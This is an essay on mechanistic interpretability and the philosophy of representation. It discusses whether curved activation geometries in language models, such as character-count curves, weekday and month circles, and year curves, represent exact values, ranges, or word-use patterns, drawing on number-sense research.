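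Near the end of the network, the remaining space and the length of the likely next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that are too long, such as "aluminum" when 8 characters are left, from words that fit, such as "tin". On real text, a boundary based on average activations scored 0.91, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Some of the errors occur because Haiku expected a different word, so a misplaced line break doesn't always mean that the count was wrong.

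### Ten features or one curve

The researchers found the curve through individual features, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these respond to different ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, and together they tile the curve. A reconstruction from these ten features closely matches the curve, apart from slight kinks near each feature's direction. Crosscoders of different sizes found features with much the same ranges, so this tiling is less arbitrary than it may seem. Some features did split, however. Of three features for roughly 20 to 45 characters, one responded at any line width, one responded more to wide lines, and one responded more to lines that were nearly full.

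Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, each with its own drawbacks. Describing the computation feature by feature has what they call a "complexity tax". If there are ten features for the count and ten for the width, describing one boundary head may take 100 separate interactions, whereas the geometric description needs one rotation. But the geometric description takes more of the researchers' time, and is hard to find unless they already know which quantity to look for. Their first attempt to find it without the features failed because they trained probes for the wrong quantities.

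The features were also hard to interpret. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the researchers tested them on text wrapped at known widths. T-Tech found that automatic labels for similar features in open models often sounded plausible but did not describe the features' role in tracking position.

It is less obvious whether the two descriptions assign different contents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the properties a network represents from the vehicles that represent them. The descriptions in terms of ten features and one curve could differ about the vehicles but agree about the content. We can test this by checking whether they count the same cases as errors.

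Suppose a line of up to 60 characters has 54 so far, but the activation is at the curve's point for 46. Both of the features mentioned above are active, and their labels, "35 to 55" and "45 to 65", are both true of 54, so we find no error if we read the labels one at a time. On the curve, however, the activation represents 46, which is 8 too low. Only the curve's content explains why the model would treat the line as having room for "aluminum" when it has 6 characters left.

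The disagreement disappears if we read the two features together, because their relative strengths also pick out 46. Each feature's strength then helps specify a position, whereas on the direction view it measures how strongly a concept is present. The combined features therefore assign the same content as the curve, but their labels assign a coarser content when read separately.

### What makes a count wrong

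The example assumed that the activation should match the number of characters in the line, and a theory of content has to explain why. If the standard for a correct activation were whatever the activation responds to, every cause would count as correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, treats solving it as a test that any theory of content must pass. We therefore need a standard of error that is independent of what causes the activation.

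One could reply that a state can be a representation without any such standard. Yetman proposes four conditions as sufficient for representation. They require a state to carry information that the system uses for robust behaviour, but none of them concerns error. Yetman also argues against tying representation to success, because someone who always lines up a map's compass the wrong way round still has a map, even though they reliably get lost. This is a good reason not to require success in every case, but we still need to know which of the many things an activation carries information about determines whether it is correct.

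Gurnee and colleagues found a concrete example of the problem. Some of the attention heads that measure lines normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In diffs (listings of code changes), they attend instead to the symbol "@@", after which it may make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted this symbol into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the lines, the heads attended to it as well as to the earlier line break, and the model no longer predicted a line break as it should.

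To test whether any two odd characters would have this effect, the researchers tried 180 different pairs. Without an insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs reduced it moderately, and a line break remained the most likely prediction. The few that badly disrupted this prediction were mostly symbols used in code or as separators, and the counting heads also attended to many of these. The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model to compare two lengths. If the text after the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model chose the alternative as shorter, as expected if it counted from the symbol.

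Suppose that an activation does measure length from the "@@", in diffs and in ordinary prose. Whether it is wrong depends on what we take it to represent:

| The activation represents the length since | "@@" in a diff | "@@" in prose |
|---|---|---|
| The last line break | Wrong | Wrong |
| The last line break or "@@" | Right | Right |
| The start of the line in the document's layout | Right | Wrong |

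Shea holds that correct representations help explain success and incorrect ones help explain failure. If starting again at "@@" helps the model with diffs, the last row fits this pattern best. If the first row were right, the model would succeed with diffs because it had the length wrong, and if the second were right, it would fail with prose although it had the length right. Gurnee and colleagues suggest why starting again might be useful in a diff, but they don't measure whether it is. Their result for prose doesn't by itself rule out any of the three rows.

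Labelling directions one at a time doesn't help us choose between the rows. If some of the texts that activate a feature contain an inserted "@@", a labeller can include them in the label, and then they are not errors. A labeller who instead treats them as false positives is using a standard that didn't come from the activations.

The shape of the curve does somewhat better. The point for 20 characters lies between the points for 19 and 21, whatever caused the activation to land there on a particular occasion. So once we have matched the curve to the counts, an unusual cause doesn't change what the point represents, and the point can be wrong. But all three rows describe lengths that grow by one character at a time, so the same curve fits each of them. Its shape can help determine that a point represents 20 and not 42, but not where the count begins.

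Training gives both approaches a standard for when a count is wrong. The texts Haiku learned from broke lines according to their actual length, so activations that matched those lengths improved its predictions. The heads rely on rougher cues. They estimate the length from the number of tokens since the last break, at about four characters per token, and adjust the estimate if the tokens are unusually long or short. If unusual tokens make this estimate inaccurate, the count is wrong even though the heads have responded to their usual cues. With labels, we have to apply the standard to each feature separately, while a curve needs only one rule for all its points.

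### Correcting the curve

If a misplaced point causes a mistake, moving the point to the right place should correct it. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, ran a similar test in Llama-3.1-8B, where the counts lie on a helix in three dimensions. Removing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones had little effect.

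On average, the model's line breaks missed the correct width by 13.5 characters. Todd and colleagues trained a version of the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without scoring its predictions. This reduced the average miss to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But when they inserted the improved helix positions into the original model, the average miss fell only to 12.9.

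So misplaced points on this helix probably don't explain most of the original model's mistakes, even though the model uses the helix. Training must have changed something else too, and Todd and colleagues recovered much of the improvement by copying activations from other directions or later layers. Some of the mistakes may come from errors in the model's estimate of the line width. The original model missed by an average of 32.9 characters when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, which is when the width is hardest to infer.

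In the experiment with "@@", we similarly can't tell from the attention patterns and final predictions which point moved, the width or the current count. The heads that attended to the symbol did so from line breaks, where Haiku represents the width, so the insertion may have disturbed the representation of the width more than that of the current count. To find out, one could measure both positions after inserting the symbol, then correct one at a time.

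### Two points compared

Each token has one active point on the count curve, so the curve alone is at most an organised family. The boundary heads do more, because they compare a point for the current count with a point for the line width.

This comparison meets both of Shea's conditions for an exploited correspondence. The heads respond in roughly the same way to a count of 42 in a line of 50 and a count of 92 in a line of 100, and in both cases what matters for the task is that 8 characters are left. The relation between the two points also explains how the model can place line breaks correctly at many widths. It is therefore reasonable to say that this relation represents the remaining space, in Shea's strict sense of structural representation. The case is stronger than for the weekday circle, where no one has found a component that compares two days.

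A single head's comparison represents the remaining space only roughly, since its output is much the same for 5 and 17 characters left. The model represents the amount precisely by adding the heads' outputs together, and the sum is again a single point on a curve. The model therefore represents the remaining space twice, once as the relation between two points and once as the position of a single point.

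The relation between the count and the width can also rarely be wrong by itself, because if the points for both are right, the difference between them is normally right too. With place cells, two cells can each fire in the right place while a false link between them represents a shortcut that doesn't exist. A boundary head could make a comparable mistake if the curves were unevenly spaced, so that the same 8 characters took up more of the curve in one place than in another. Some unevenness is likely, because the features for high counts cover wider ranges than those for low counts.

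It is also uncertain whether the relation always concerns characters. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found the same arrangement of two aligned curves in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three attention heads compare the current position with a target length, both when the model has to write a ten-word sentence and when it has to end a string of random characters. They also seem to be active near the ends of DNA sequences, tweets and table cells.

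These tasks use different units, but the activation for a given target length in one task is most similar to the activation for a fixed multiple of that length in another. The same point could therefore represent a number of words in one text and a larger number of characters in another, with the context determining the unit. Alternatively, the heads could measure everything in tokens, which would also produce a roughly constant conversion rate between words and characters. One could distinguish these possibilities by varying the number of tokens in a string while keeping the number of characters the same.

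## How fine a value a point expresses

Suppose an activation lands at the point for 42 characters on Claude 3.5 Haiku's count curve. It might represent the line as having exactly 42 characters, or as having somewhere from 38 to 46. If the line has 44, only the second would be accurate. Philosophers and psychologists have debated a similar question about how people and animals perceive number, and much of that debate applies to curves in networks.

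### General and specific properties

A determinable is a general property, and its determinates are more specific ways of having it. Scarlet and crimson are determinates of red, and red is a determinate of being coloured. A surface can't be both scarlet and crimson all over, and it can't be red without being some exact shade.

The word "red" represents a color without specifying its exact shade. Similarly, a state can represent a collection as having between 18 and 22 items, although the collection must have an exact number. That content is imprecise but definite, because it is correct for five numbers and wrong for all others. Content is indeterminate when there is no fact about exactly when it is correct. If nothing determines whether a state means "between 18 and 22" or "between 17 and 23", there is no fact about whether it is correct for 23 items.

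"Tuesday" is a determinate of "day of the week" and has determinates of its own, such as "Tuesday morning". A network that represents nothing finer than days is imprecise about the time, but its Tuesday point can still have definite content.

### Weber's law

The approximate number system, or number sense, lets people and many animals judge roughly how many things there are without counting. Clarke and Beck (2021), in *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, describe experiments in which six-month-old infants saw displays of 8 dots until they lost interest. The infants then looked longer at displays of 4 or 16 dots, but not at displays of 12. Infants who had seen 16 dots noticed a change to 8 or 32, but not to 24. By nine months, infants could distinguish sets whose sizes were in a ratio of 2 to 3.

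These results fit Weber's law, under which the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio. The law also applies to length, duration, brightness and weight.

In the standard model, which Halberda (2016), in *Epistemic Limitations and Precise Estimates in Analog Magnitude Representation*, sets out, a given number of items produces a slightly different internal signal each time. The signals for $n$ items form a bell curve with a standard deviation of $wn$, where $w$ is the person's Weber fraction. With a Weber fraction of 0.15, the standard deviation is 3 for 20 items, so about two thirds of the signals fall between 17 and 23. For 40 items it is 6. If the person chooses whichever collection gives the larger signal, the chance of being right is

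$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{|n_1 - n_2|}{w\sqrt{n_1^2 + n_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $w = 0.15$, this gives:

| Numbers compared | 20 and 40 | 20 and 24 | 40 and 48 | 40 and 44 | 20 and 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 99.9% | 80% | 80% | 67% | 59% |

A difference of 4 is harder to notice at 40 than at 20, but 40 and 48 are as hard to tell apart as 20 and 24, since both pairs have a ratio of 5 to 6.

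The formula never gives an accuracy of exactly 50 per cent for two different numbers. Halberda stresses this in disputing the common claim that people can't distinguish eight from nine at all. In data from more than 10,000 people aged 10 to 85, accuracy fell smoothly as the numbers got closer. In a 1965 experiment, a pigeon chose correctly between 45 and 50 about 70 per cent of the time, and the formula with $w = 0.15$ gives 69 per cent. For 10,000 against 10,001 dots it gives 50.02 per cent, so an experimenter would need tens of millions of trials to detect the difference from chance.

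Errors that follow Weber's law don't show which quantity an animal is judging. Elephants that could smell but not see two buckets of sunflower seeds usually chose the one with more seeds, and their errors followed the law. Clarke and Beck point out that the elephants may have followed the stronger smell.

### An exact number, a range or a set of probabilities

Suppose someone with a Weber fraction of 0.15 sees 22 dots and the signal comes out at 20. Whether the signal is wrong depends on what it represents:

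| What the signal represents | Is it correct? |
|---|---|
| Exactly 20 dots | No, it is 2 too low |
| Between 17 and 23 dots | Yes |
| A probability for each number, highest at 20 | Partly: it gives 22 about 80 per cent of the probability it gives 20 |

Halberda defends the first option and adds a second signal for confidence, which comes from the width of the bell curve. Someone walking towards a wall with their eyes closed becomes less and less sure how far away it is, but still expects to hit it at one definite moment rather than sink into it gradually. Halberda concludes that the brain represents one exact distance and, separately, how uncertain that distance is.

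The example is good evidence that we take ourselves to have one exact position. It doesn't rule out contents that specify a range, because "between two and four feet away" also implies that there is some exact distance. *Distinguishing the specific from the recognitional and the canonical* (2021) gives a better argument for exact contents. Someone who sees a group of things can represent them as being "that many", which picks out one specific number even if the person couldn't recognise the same number again.

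Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, develops the second option from Christopher Peacocke's work. Peacocke noted that we can tell just by looking that a page has three strokes on it, but not that it has 29, and called the content of perception analog in the second case. Beck replies that this ability fades gradually above three, so there is no natural cut-off. He therefore calls a content analog if recognition gets gradually harder as the quantity grows. On this view, a perception of seven strokes could represent anything from five to nine, and a perception of 27 could represent perhaps 20 to 34.

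It is hard to say where the range ends, because a bell curve has no edges. One standard deviation either side of 20 gives 17 to 23, and two give 14 to 26. If nothing about the person favours one of these ranges, the content is indeterminate as well as imprecise. Content that assigned probabilities to values would not need a range with ends, but Beck doubts that perceptual experience assigns probabilities.

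Clarke and Beck leave all three options open. They argue only that the system represents numbers, against critics who say its judgements are too imprecise for that. They reply that "240 pounds" and "as heavy as an NFL linebacker" can both represent someone's weight. They attribute the imprecision to how the system represents a number, not to what it represents.

Ball, in *Sizes, Ratios, Approximations*, objects that the two are hard to separate. If a collection has nine items, it is correct to say that it has roughly eight but incorrect to say that it has eight. Ball seems to be right, because if content determines whether a state is correct, "eight" and "roughly eight" are different contents.

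### Numbers, ratios and pure magnitudes

A separate disagreement is about which kind of quantity the number sense represents. The philosopher Tyler Burge proposed that it represents pure magnitudes, an idea from ancient Greek mathematics. A pure magnitude can stand in ratios to others, but it is not specified as either coming in whole units, like a number of apples, or varying continuously, like a length.

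Clarke and Beck reply that the number of things depends on what we count as one thing, whereas their total weight doesn't. Four couples are eight people, but they weigh the same under either description. The number sense also seems to depend on what counts as one thing. When experimenters joined pairs of dots with thin lines, people judged there to be fewer items, although the lines hardly changed the total area. A small gap in each line greatly reduced the effect.

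Burge and two colleagues answered that a pure magnitude could measure how many members a group has, and that this measurement would also depend on what counts as a member. In *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, Clarke and Beck respond that such a magnitude is just a natural number under another name. They add that pure magnitudes include ratios like that of a square's diagonal to its side, and that there is no evidence that the number sense is sensitive to them.

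Clarke and Beck also think the system represents fractions. Six-month-olds who had repeatedly seen blue pellets and yellow shapes in a ratio of 4 to 1 looked longer at a ratio of 2 to 1, even though the total numbers had varied. But Ball notes that this shows only that infants compare ratios. We can add the fractions a half and three quarters, but it makes no sense to add the ratios "one is to two" and "three is to four", and the infants didn't have to add anything.

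*The approximate number system represents magnitude and precision* (2021) proposes instead that brains store a number roughly as scientific notation does, with one part for the digits and one for the scale, so each state carries both a magnitude and a degree of precision. In *Positing numerosities may be metaphysically extravagant; positing representation of numerosities is not*, Brown argues that other contents also fit the evidence, unless we assume the system must represent something our science already recognises.

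Clarke and Beck admit that they have no general theory of content that settles whether the system represents numbers. They say the leading theories, including Shea's and Neander's, don't distinguish contents finely enough. This matters for curved features too, because a theory might use a curve's structure to explain why one point corresponds to 42 and the next to 43 without settling whether the first means "42" or "about 42".

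### Resolution and degrees of being analog

The choice between an exact value and a range arises even for a clock. A second hand that moves in steps stays at the 15-second mark for a whole second. In *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, Maley says that many times could correspond to that one position, and we treat them as equivalent, or the position could represent the whole set of times from, say, 14.5 to 15.5 seconds. Maley doesn't choose between these interpretations, even though we know everything about how the clock works, so knowing a network's mechanism equally well might not settle the matter either.

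Maley insists that resolution is a property of the representation, not of what it represents. A stopwatch that shows thousandths of a second represents the same thing as one that shows whole seconds. By the same reasoning, a weekday circle with only seven usable positions could represent time at a resolution of one day, so its low resolution alone doesn't show that it represents something else, such as the names of the days.

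On John Kulvicki's account, analog representations have contents at several levels of generality. *The Structure of Analog Representation* (Lee, Myers and Rabin 2022) explains this as a range of vehicles corresponding to a range of contents. If a thermometer's column is between 5 and 6 centimetres high, the temperature is between 25 and 30 degrees, and someone too far away to read the exact height can still learn that much. A curve of years would work in the same way, with one stretch for the 1980s and a longer one for the twentieth century. On this account, the curve represents determinables as well as determinates. If every year were the same distance from every other, no set of years would form a stretch, and "the 1980s" would be no more natural a group than ten years chosen at random.

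Lee, Myers and Rabin think that this is a sign of analog representation, not what makes a representation analog. They imagine a map key that assigns 100 shades of red to 100 population densities one at a time, where darker shades happen to stand for denser populations. Ranges of shade correspond to ranges of density, but the key is only a list. For them, a system is analog if the rule that assigns contents uses the structure, as in "darker means denser". The list circuit and the turning circuit for weekday questions differ in a similar way.

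They also measure how analog a system is in three ways:

- *Mirroring* is the largest share of the system in which the structures match perfectly. If the two darkest of 100 shades have each other's densities, removing one shade and one density restores the match, so the score is 0.99.
- *Purity* is the share of distinctions that depend on structure. Suppose ten letters stand for ten cities, and three sizes of letter stand for small, medium and large populations. The sizes have an order but the letters are just names, so purity is 3/(3 + 10), or about 0.23.
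- *Mass* is the number of structurally distinct positions. A heat map with 1,000 colours has a mass of 1,000, and one with ten colours has a mass of ten, although both can have perfect mirroring and purity.

This theory fits circles better than Maley's because it doesn't require values to be ordered from less to more. For example, a photograph uses hues to represent hues, even though no hue is greater than another. A ring with the seven weekdays evenly spaced around it has perfect mirroring and purity, and a mass of seven. Its mass would be larger if the points between the days also had contents.

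Mass is the measure closest to the grain question, but it is a count of the positions that have contents, so we can't use it to determine which positions have them. It also doesn't account for noise. If a printer blurred the 1,000-colour map so badly that a reader could distinguish only ten colours, the map's mass would stay the same.

### Continuous vehicles and coarse contents

In 2000 the psychologists Charles Gallistel and Rochel Gelman argued that the number sense represents real numbers, including irrational ones such as √2. They reasoned that the brain represents number with the same kind of continuous quantity it uses for duration, and that real numbers are continuous but whole numbers aren't.

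Clarke and Beck deny that we can infer whether a content is continuous or discrete from whether its vehicle is. Computers use continuous voltages to represent 0 and 1, and the symbol "√2" is one discrete mark that represents an irrational number exactly. Weber's law doesn't require a continuous vehicle. The number of neurons firing above some threshold is always a whole number, but with the right kind of noise it would produce the pattern of errors that Weber's law describes.

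The law is still some evidence about how the vehicles are arranged. Beck compares a firing rate that rises with line length with a binary code. A little noise in the firing rate turns 40 into 39 or 41. In binary, 40 is 101000. Changing one digit can turn it into 100000, which is 32, but turning it into 39, which is 100111, takes four changes. People confuse 40 with 39 more often than with 32, so their vehicles are probably arranged in order of the lengths they represent.

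### When an intermediate point has content

A smooth curve through a network's activations therefore doesn't show that every point on it has its own content. Gupta and colleagues' requirements for the arcs between weekdays suggest two general criteria:

1. Inputs with an intermediate value of the concept put the activation at the intermediate point.
2. Later processing treats the activation there as having that intermediate value.

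The first criterion excludes points that occur only through noise. A point meets it if an intermediate value would produce that point. The exact point need not have occurred before, since even a honeybee's first four-waggle dance stands for a distance.

The second criterion requires the output to change as it should for the intermediate value. A gradual change is not enough, because it can occur near a model's last layer even if the points between two words represent nothing. If later layers treat everything near Monday's point as Monday, a small displacement from that point is only noise.

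The early weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B fails both tests for time of day. Clock times barely move the activation, and later layers respond as if there were seven separate states, so each point is best interpreted as representing a whole day.

A line of text can't have 42.5 characters, so a point halfway between 42 and 43 on Haiku's character-count curve can't correctly represent a line's exact length. It could represent "42 or 43", or an estimate of 42.5, just as the average number of children per family can be 2.4. To tell which, one would have to find a later computation that uses the fractional part.

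Qwen3-4B's estimate of a carry is a better candidate for intermediate contents. If Wen and colleagues are right, values such as 0.9 and 1.2 are meaningful because they reflect the columns further to the right. But the model rounds the estimate down, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.6 normally has no effect on its answer. The estimate therefore clearly meets the first criterion but only partly meets the second.

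Temperature would allow a cleaner test, because there are temperatures between any two others. One could take a sentence about 10 °C, move the activation halfway along the curve toward the point for 20 °C, and ask the model for the temperature in Fahrenheit. If the halfway point means 15 °C, the answer should be 59 °F. If the model answers 50 or 68, it is treating the point as one of the two original temperatures. One would also have to check that texts about 15 °C produce activations at the halfway point.

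Colour is harder because people divide it into categories. The wavelengths in a rainbow change continuously, but we see bands, and we distinguish two wavelengths more easily if they fall on opposite sides of a boundary, such as the one between red and orange. Beck classes this kind of perception as digital. A language model that learns mostly from colour words could also represent hue in steps, so the continuity of hue doesn't guarantee that the model's contents are fine. On a circle of hues, the arc from yellow to blue should pass through green, while the straight line between them passes closer to the centre, where greys might be. Asking a model for the numerical colour code at several points along each path would show how finely it uses those points.

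### Do language models compress large numbers?

One explanation of Weber's law is that the brain places numbers on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, where larger numbers are closer together.

This seems to conflict with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that a straight line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly. If positions along that line followed the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 99, a straight-line fit would explain only about 80 per cent of the variation. But a curve in several dimensions can contain both patterns, with one direction that follows $n$ and another that follows $\log n$. A search for the directions of greatest variation may find the logarithmic one, while a probe trained to predict $n$ will find the linear one. Testing which spacing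 the model uses would require changing each direction separately and measuring the effect on the model's answers.

Whether compression produces Weber's law depends on the noise. Beck notes that the law follows from a logarithmic scale with constant noise, or from a linear scale with noise that grows in proportion to the number. If the points for large numbers were closer together but also less noisy, large numbers would not be harder to tell apart.

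The errors of language models suggest at most a partial resemblance to the human number sense. A person who glances at 82 dots is more likely to think there are 83 than 92, but GPT-J's wrong sums are most often off by exactly 10. Its circles with short periods also separate 82 from 83 as well as they separate 2 from 3, contrary to Weber's law.

The character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku look more like the number sense. The model has to estimate them, and the features for long lines cover wider ranges than those for short ones. One could test whether Weber's law holds for these counts by shifting the count by the same number of characters in short and long lines. If it does, a shift of five characters should change the predicted line break more often at 30 characters than at 120.

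## Days or words for days

Even if each point on a language model's weekday circle stands for a whole day, the circle's domain could still be either days or words for days, because calendar circles match both the calendar and the way people write about it. For example, writers mention March alongside April more often than alongside September.

### How word counts produce a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that writers' habits are enough to produce a circle. They begin with word embedding models, which are simpler than language models. These assign each word one fixed vector and learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. For words $i$ and $j$, the quantity they learn is approximately

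$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words together and $P_iP_j$ is what it would be by chance. Training looks for vectors whose dot products match the table $M$ as closely as possible.

Suppose that $M$ has the same value, $C(d)$, for any two months that are $d$ months apart, so that January and March have the same value as November and January. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry and find that it is approximately true of Wikipedia.

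The best vectors come from patterns across the months that keep their shape when we multiply them by $M$. Give each month $j$ the value $\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j = 2\pi j/12$. Multiplying by the table replaces month $i$'s value with a weighted sum of all twelve. The month $d$ places before $i$ and the month $d$ places after it together contribute

$$C(d)\left[\cos(\theta_i - \delta) + \cos(\theta_i + \delta)\right] = 2\,C(d)\cos\delta\,\cos\theta_i, \qquad \delta = 2\pi d/12.$$

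Every contribution is a multiple of $\cos\theta_i$, so the cosine pattern changes only in size. The sine pattern grows by the same factor, so using both as coordinates puts the months on a circle.

Patterns that rise and fall several times a year also keep their shape. Patterns with larger growth factors account for more of the variation between the vectors. Suppose $C$ falls evenly from 6 for a month with itself to 0 for months half a year apart. The yearly pattern then has a growth factor of 14.9, and no faster pattern has a factor above 2. Once we subtract the average vector, the circle accounts for 83 per cent of the variation between the months.

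Years run along a line instead of a cycle, and similar reasoning predicts an open curve with ripples from the faster patterns. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes for months and years in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

### Removing the links between months

They then edited the Wikipedia table so that every pair of months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict, to imitate removing all the sentences that mention two months. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out when looking for the circle, because "may" is also a verb.)

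The order survives because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In the theory that Karkada and colleagues propose, each word $i$ has a time of year $t_i$ at which it is most common, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big),$$

where $g$ is highest at zero. If nothing but the time of year links two words, then averaging over the year makes their association depend only on the gap between $t_i$ and $t_j$. All the seasonal words therefore share one circular pattern, which gets stronger as their number grows, while the twelve months supply only 144 entries of the table. Adding ten strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order of the months from the edited table. The words "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it.

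The time of year is a hidden variable that explains the word counts. However, the embedding model would have learned the same circle if seasons were fictional and everyone wrote about them in the same way, so this explanation doesn't establish that the circle represents the time of year.

### A month circle in a network that handles only words

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network whose domain is hardly in doubt. Its input is a list of 10,000 ones and zeros that records which words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. The network has to compress this list into a shorter vector and then rebuild it. The directions for the months form a circle, and the direction for "Christmas" points towards December.

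The circle helps the network fit the words into a shorter vector. Because the directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlap, "December" helps the network rebuild "Christmas" when a passage contains both. If a passage mentions every month, the months' contributions to "Christmas" almost cancel, so the network does not add the word by mistake. When Prieto and colleagues gave the network a longer vector, the months' directions moved closer to right angles with one another and the circle disappeared.

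This network's inputs, outputs and training signal are all about which words are in a passage. Its December direction can therefore be wrong only about whether the passage contains the word "December". The circle matches the calendar and improves the network's performance because it matches which words occur together. So finding a calendar-shaped circle in a network, even one the network uses, is not enough to show that the network represents the calendar.

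Prieto and colleagues contrast these *presence-coding* features with *value-coding* ones, which represent a quantity the network needs for a calculation. They trained another network to give the rough compass direction from one American city to another, which depends on where the cities are. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no pattern of co-occurrence to copy, but it still learned a map. A probe trained on this map predicted the coordinates of cities it had not seen with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent when they removed everything except the map, and to 22 per cent when they removed the map.

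Word counts could produce the circle of months in a language model, and later layers could then use that circle to answer questions about the calendar, at least to identify the month a question starts from.

### Where the calendar and the text differ

One way to make progress is to look for places where patterns in text don't match the calendar. Modell and colleagues provide a method for comparing distances. They suppose that, for nearby values of a concept, the cosine between two activations is a decreasing function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between the values. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for small $d$ the activations are about

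$$\sqrt{2 - 2g(d^2)} \approx \sqrt{-2g'(0)}\;d$$

apart. Adding up many small steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances within the concept, even if we know almost nothing else about $g$.

For the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2, lengths along the curve matched differences in $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, with a correlation of 0.99, rather than differences in years. GPT-2 was released in 2019. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. In the Wikipedia embeddings, Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curve at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of articles about those years.

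If these curves represent years, their spacing is distorted, like that of a tourist map that enlarges the city centre. If they represent how people write about years, the same spacing may be accurate. We can't tell from the shape alone which of the two they represent.

The curves represent more than strings of letters. In Gemma, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the twelve months form a better circle in later layers. That doesn't show that the circle represents months, since writers use the month's name differently from the verb "may". The activations also retain traces of the written form. Gemma processes numbers digit by digit, and its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar.

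### What training makes a model good at

Williams proposes deciding between domains by asking which correspondence explains the model's success. Williams takes the standard of success from the history that produced the system's behaviour. A frog, for example, snaps at small black things that fly. The habit survived because those things were usually nutritious flies, so a frog that catches a black pellet has failed.

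In a language model, the corresponding history is training. The first stage rewards the model for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next, whether or not the text is true. Many models then have a second stage in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people judge answers by their honesty and helpfulness, then what an answer means and whether it is true affect which behaviour training reinforces.

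Williams illustrates the difference by imagining that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that hardly anyone hears about it at first. A model trained before the change still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". This answer succeeds if the model's task is to predict what people write, because people still write "Warsaw", but it fails if training on ratings has given the model the task of answering correctly.

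Ratings may select for what raters believe rather than for what is true, since raters who hadn't heard the news would also prefer "Warsaw". A defender of Williams could reply that raters who check facts reward answers for being true, even if they sometimes make mistakes. This reply is plausible for capital cities but less plausible for questions that raters can't check.

The task doesn't determine the content of each internal state anyway. Millière and Buckner use "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Williams avoids this fallacy by allowing that a model trained only on prediction might represent real capitals as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, the model could first represent the true capital and then adjust its prediction away from it. Or it could rely on associations between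 country and city names without representing the capitals at all.

To distinguish these possibilities, Williams suggests changing a layer's geometry in two ways, one to match the real relation between countries and capitals more closely, and the other to match how often their names occur together. The two relations differ where a larger city is more famous than the capital, as with Sydney in Australia and Lagos in Nigeria. The change that improves performance more, judged by the standard that fits the model's training, indicates which correspondence the model exploits.

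A 2023 experiment that Williams discusses did part of this. Researchers moved two models' activations for cities away from the positions that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the right country. But both models had only been trained to predict text, so Williams argues that the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than how accurate they were. The researchers also didn't test a rival geometry based on word use.

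In the preprint, Williams says the main obstacle is that these models only ever deal with text. In the abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams still calls real-world content a live possibility, but adds that it requires "carefully eliminating alternative, more deflationary, content assignments".

GPT-2's curve of years would be a good place to try this. One could space the years evenly, or exaggerate the extra room the curve gives recent ones, and see which change improves the model's predictions. GPT-2 was not trained on ratings, so success would mean giving higher probabilities to the words that people wrote.

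There are few cases like Sydney for days of the week, because the convention that orders their names also determines which day is which. One exception is Samoa, which switched sides of the international date line in December 2011 and skipped from Thursday to Saturday. If a model were asked which day followed Thursday in Samoa that week and answered "Friday", it would be wrong about the days even though it had the names in the right order.

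### Colour words and stars

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) found a modest match between language models' activations and perceived colour, which raises the same question. A footnote explains that a perfect match was unlikely because many things besides perception influence how people use colour words.

Colour has at least three candidate domains: wavelengths of light, colours as people perceive them, and the use of colour words. Modell and colleagues found that colour names form a loop of hues in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, although their evidence that distances along the loop match differences in hue was weak. Wavelengths lie on a line, with red and violet at opposite ends, so they match a loop poorly. Perceived hue does form a loop, but the use of colour words could form one too, because the people who use them perceive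 hue that way.

The words "black" and "white" could help test whether a model's activations for colour words reflect perceived colour or word use. The two colours are as far apart in lightness as possible, but writers often mention them together. If moving their activations further apart improved the model's answers about colour, that would be evidence for perceived colour. Worse predictions of ordinary text, with no improvement in those answers, would be evidence for word use.

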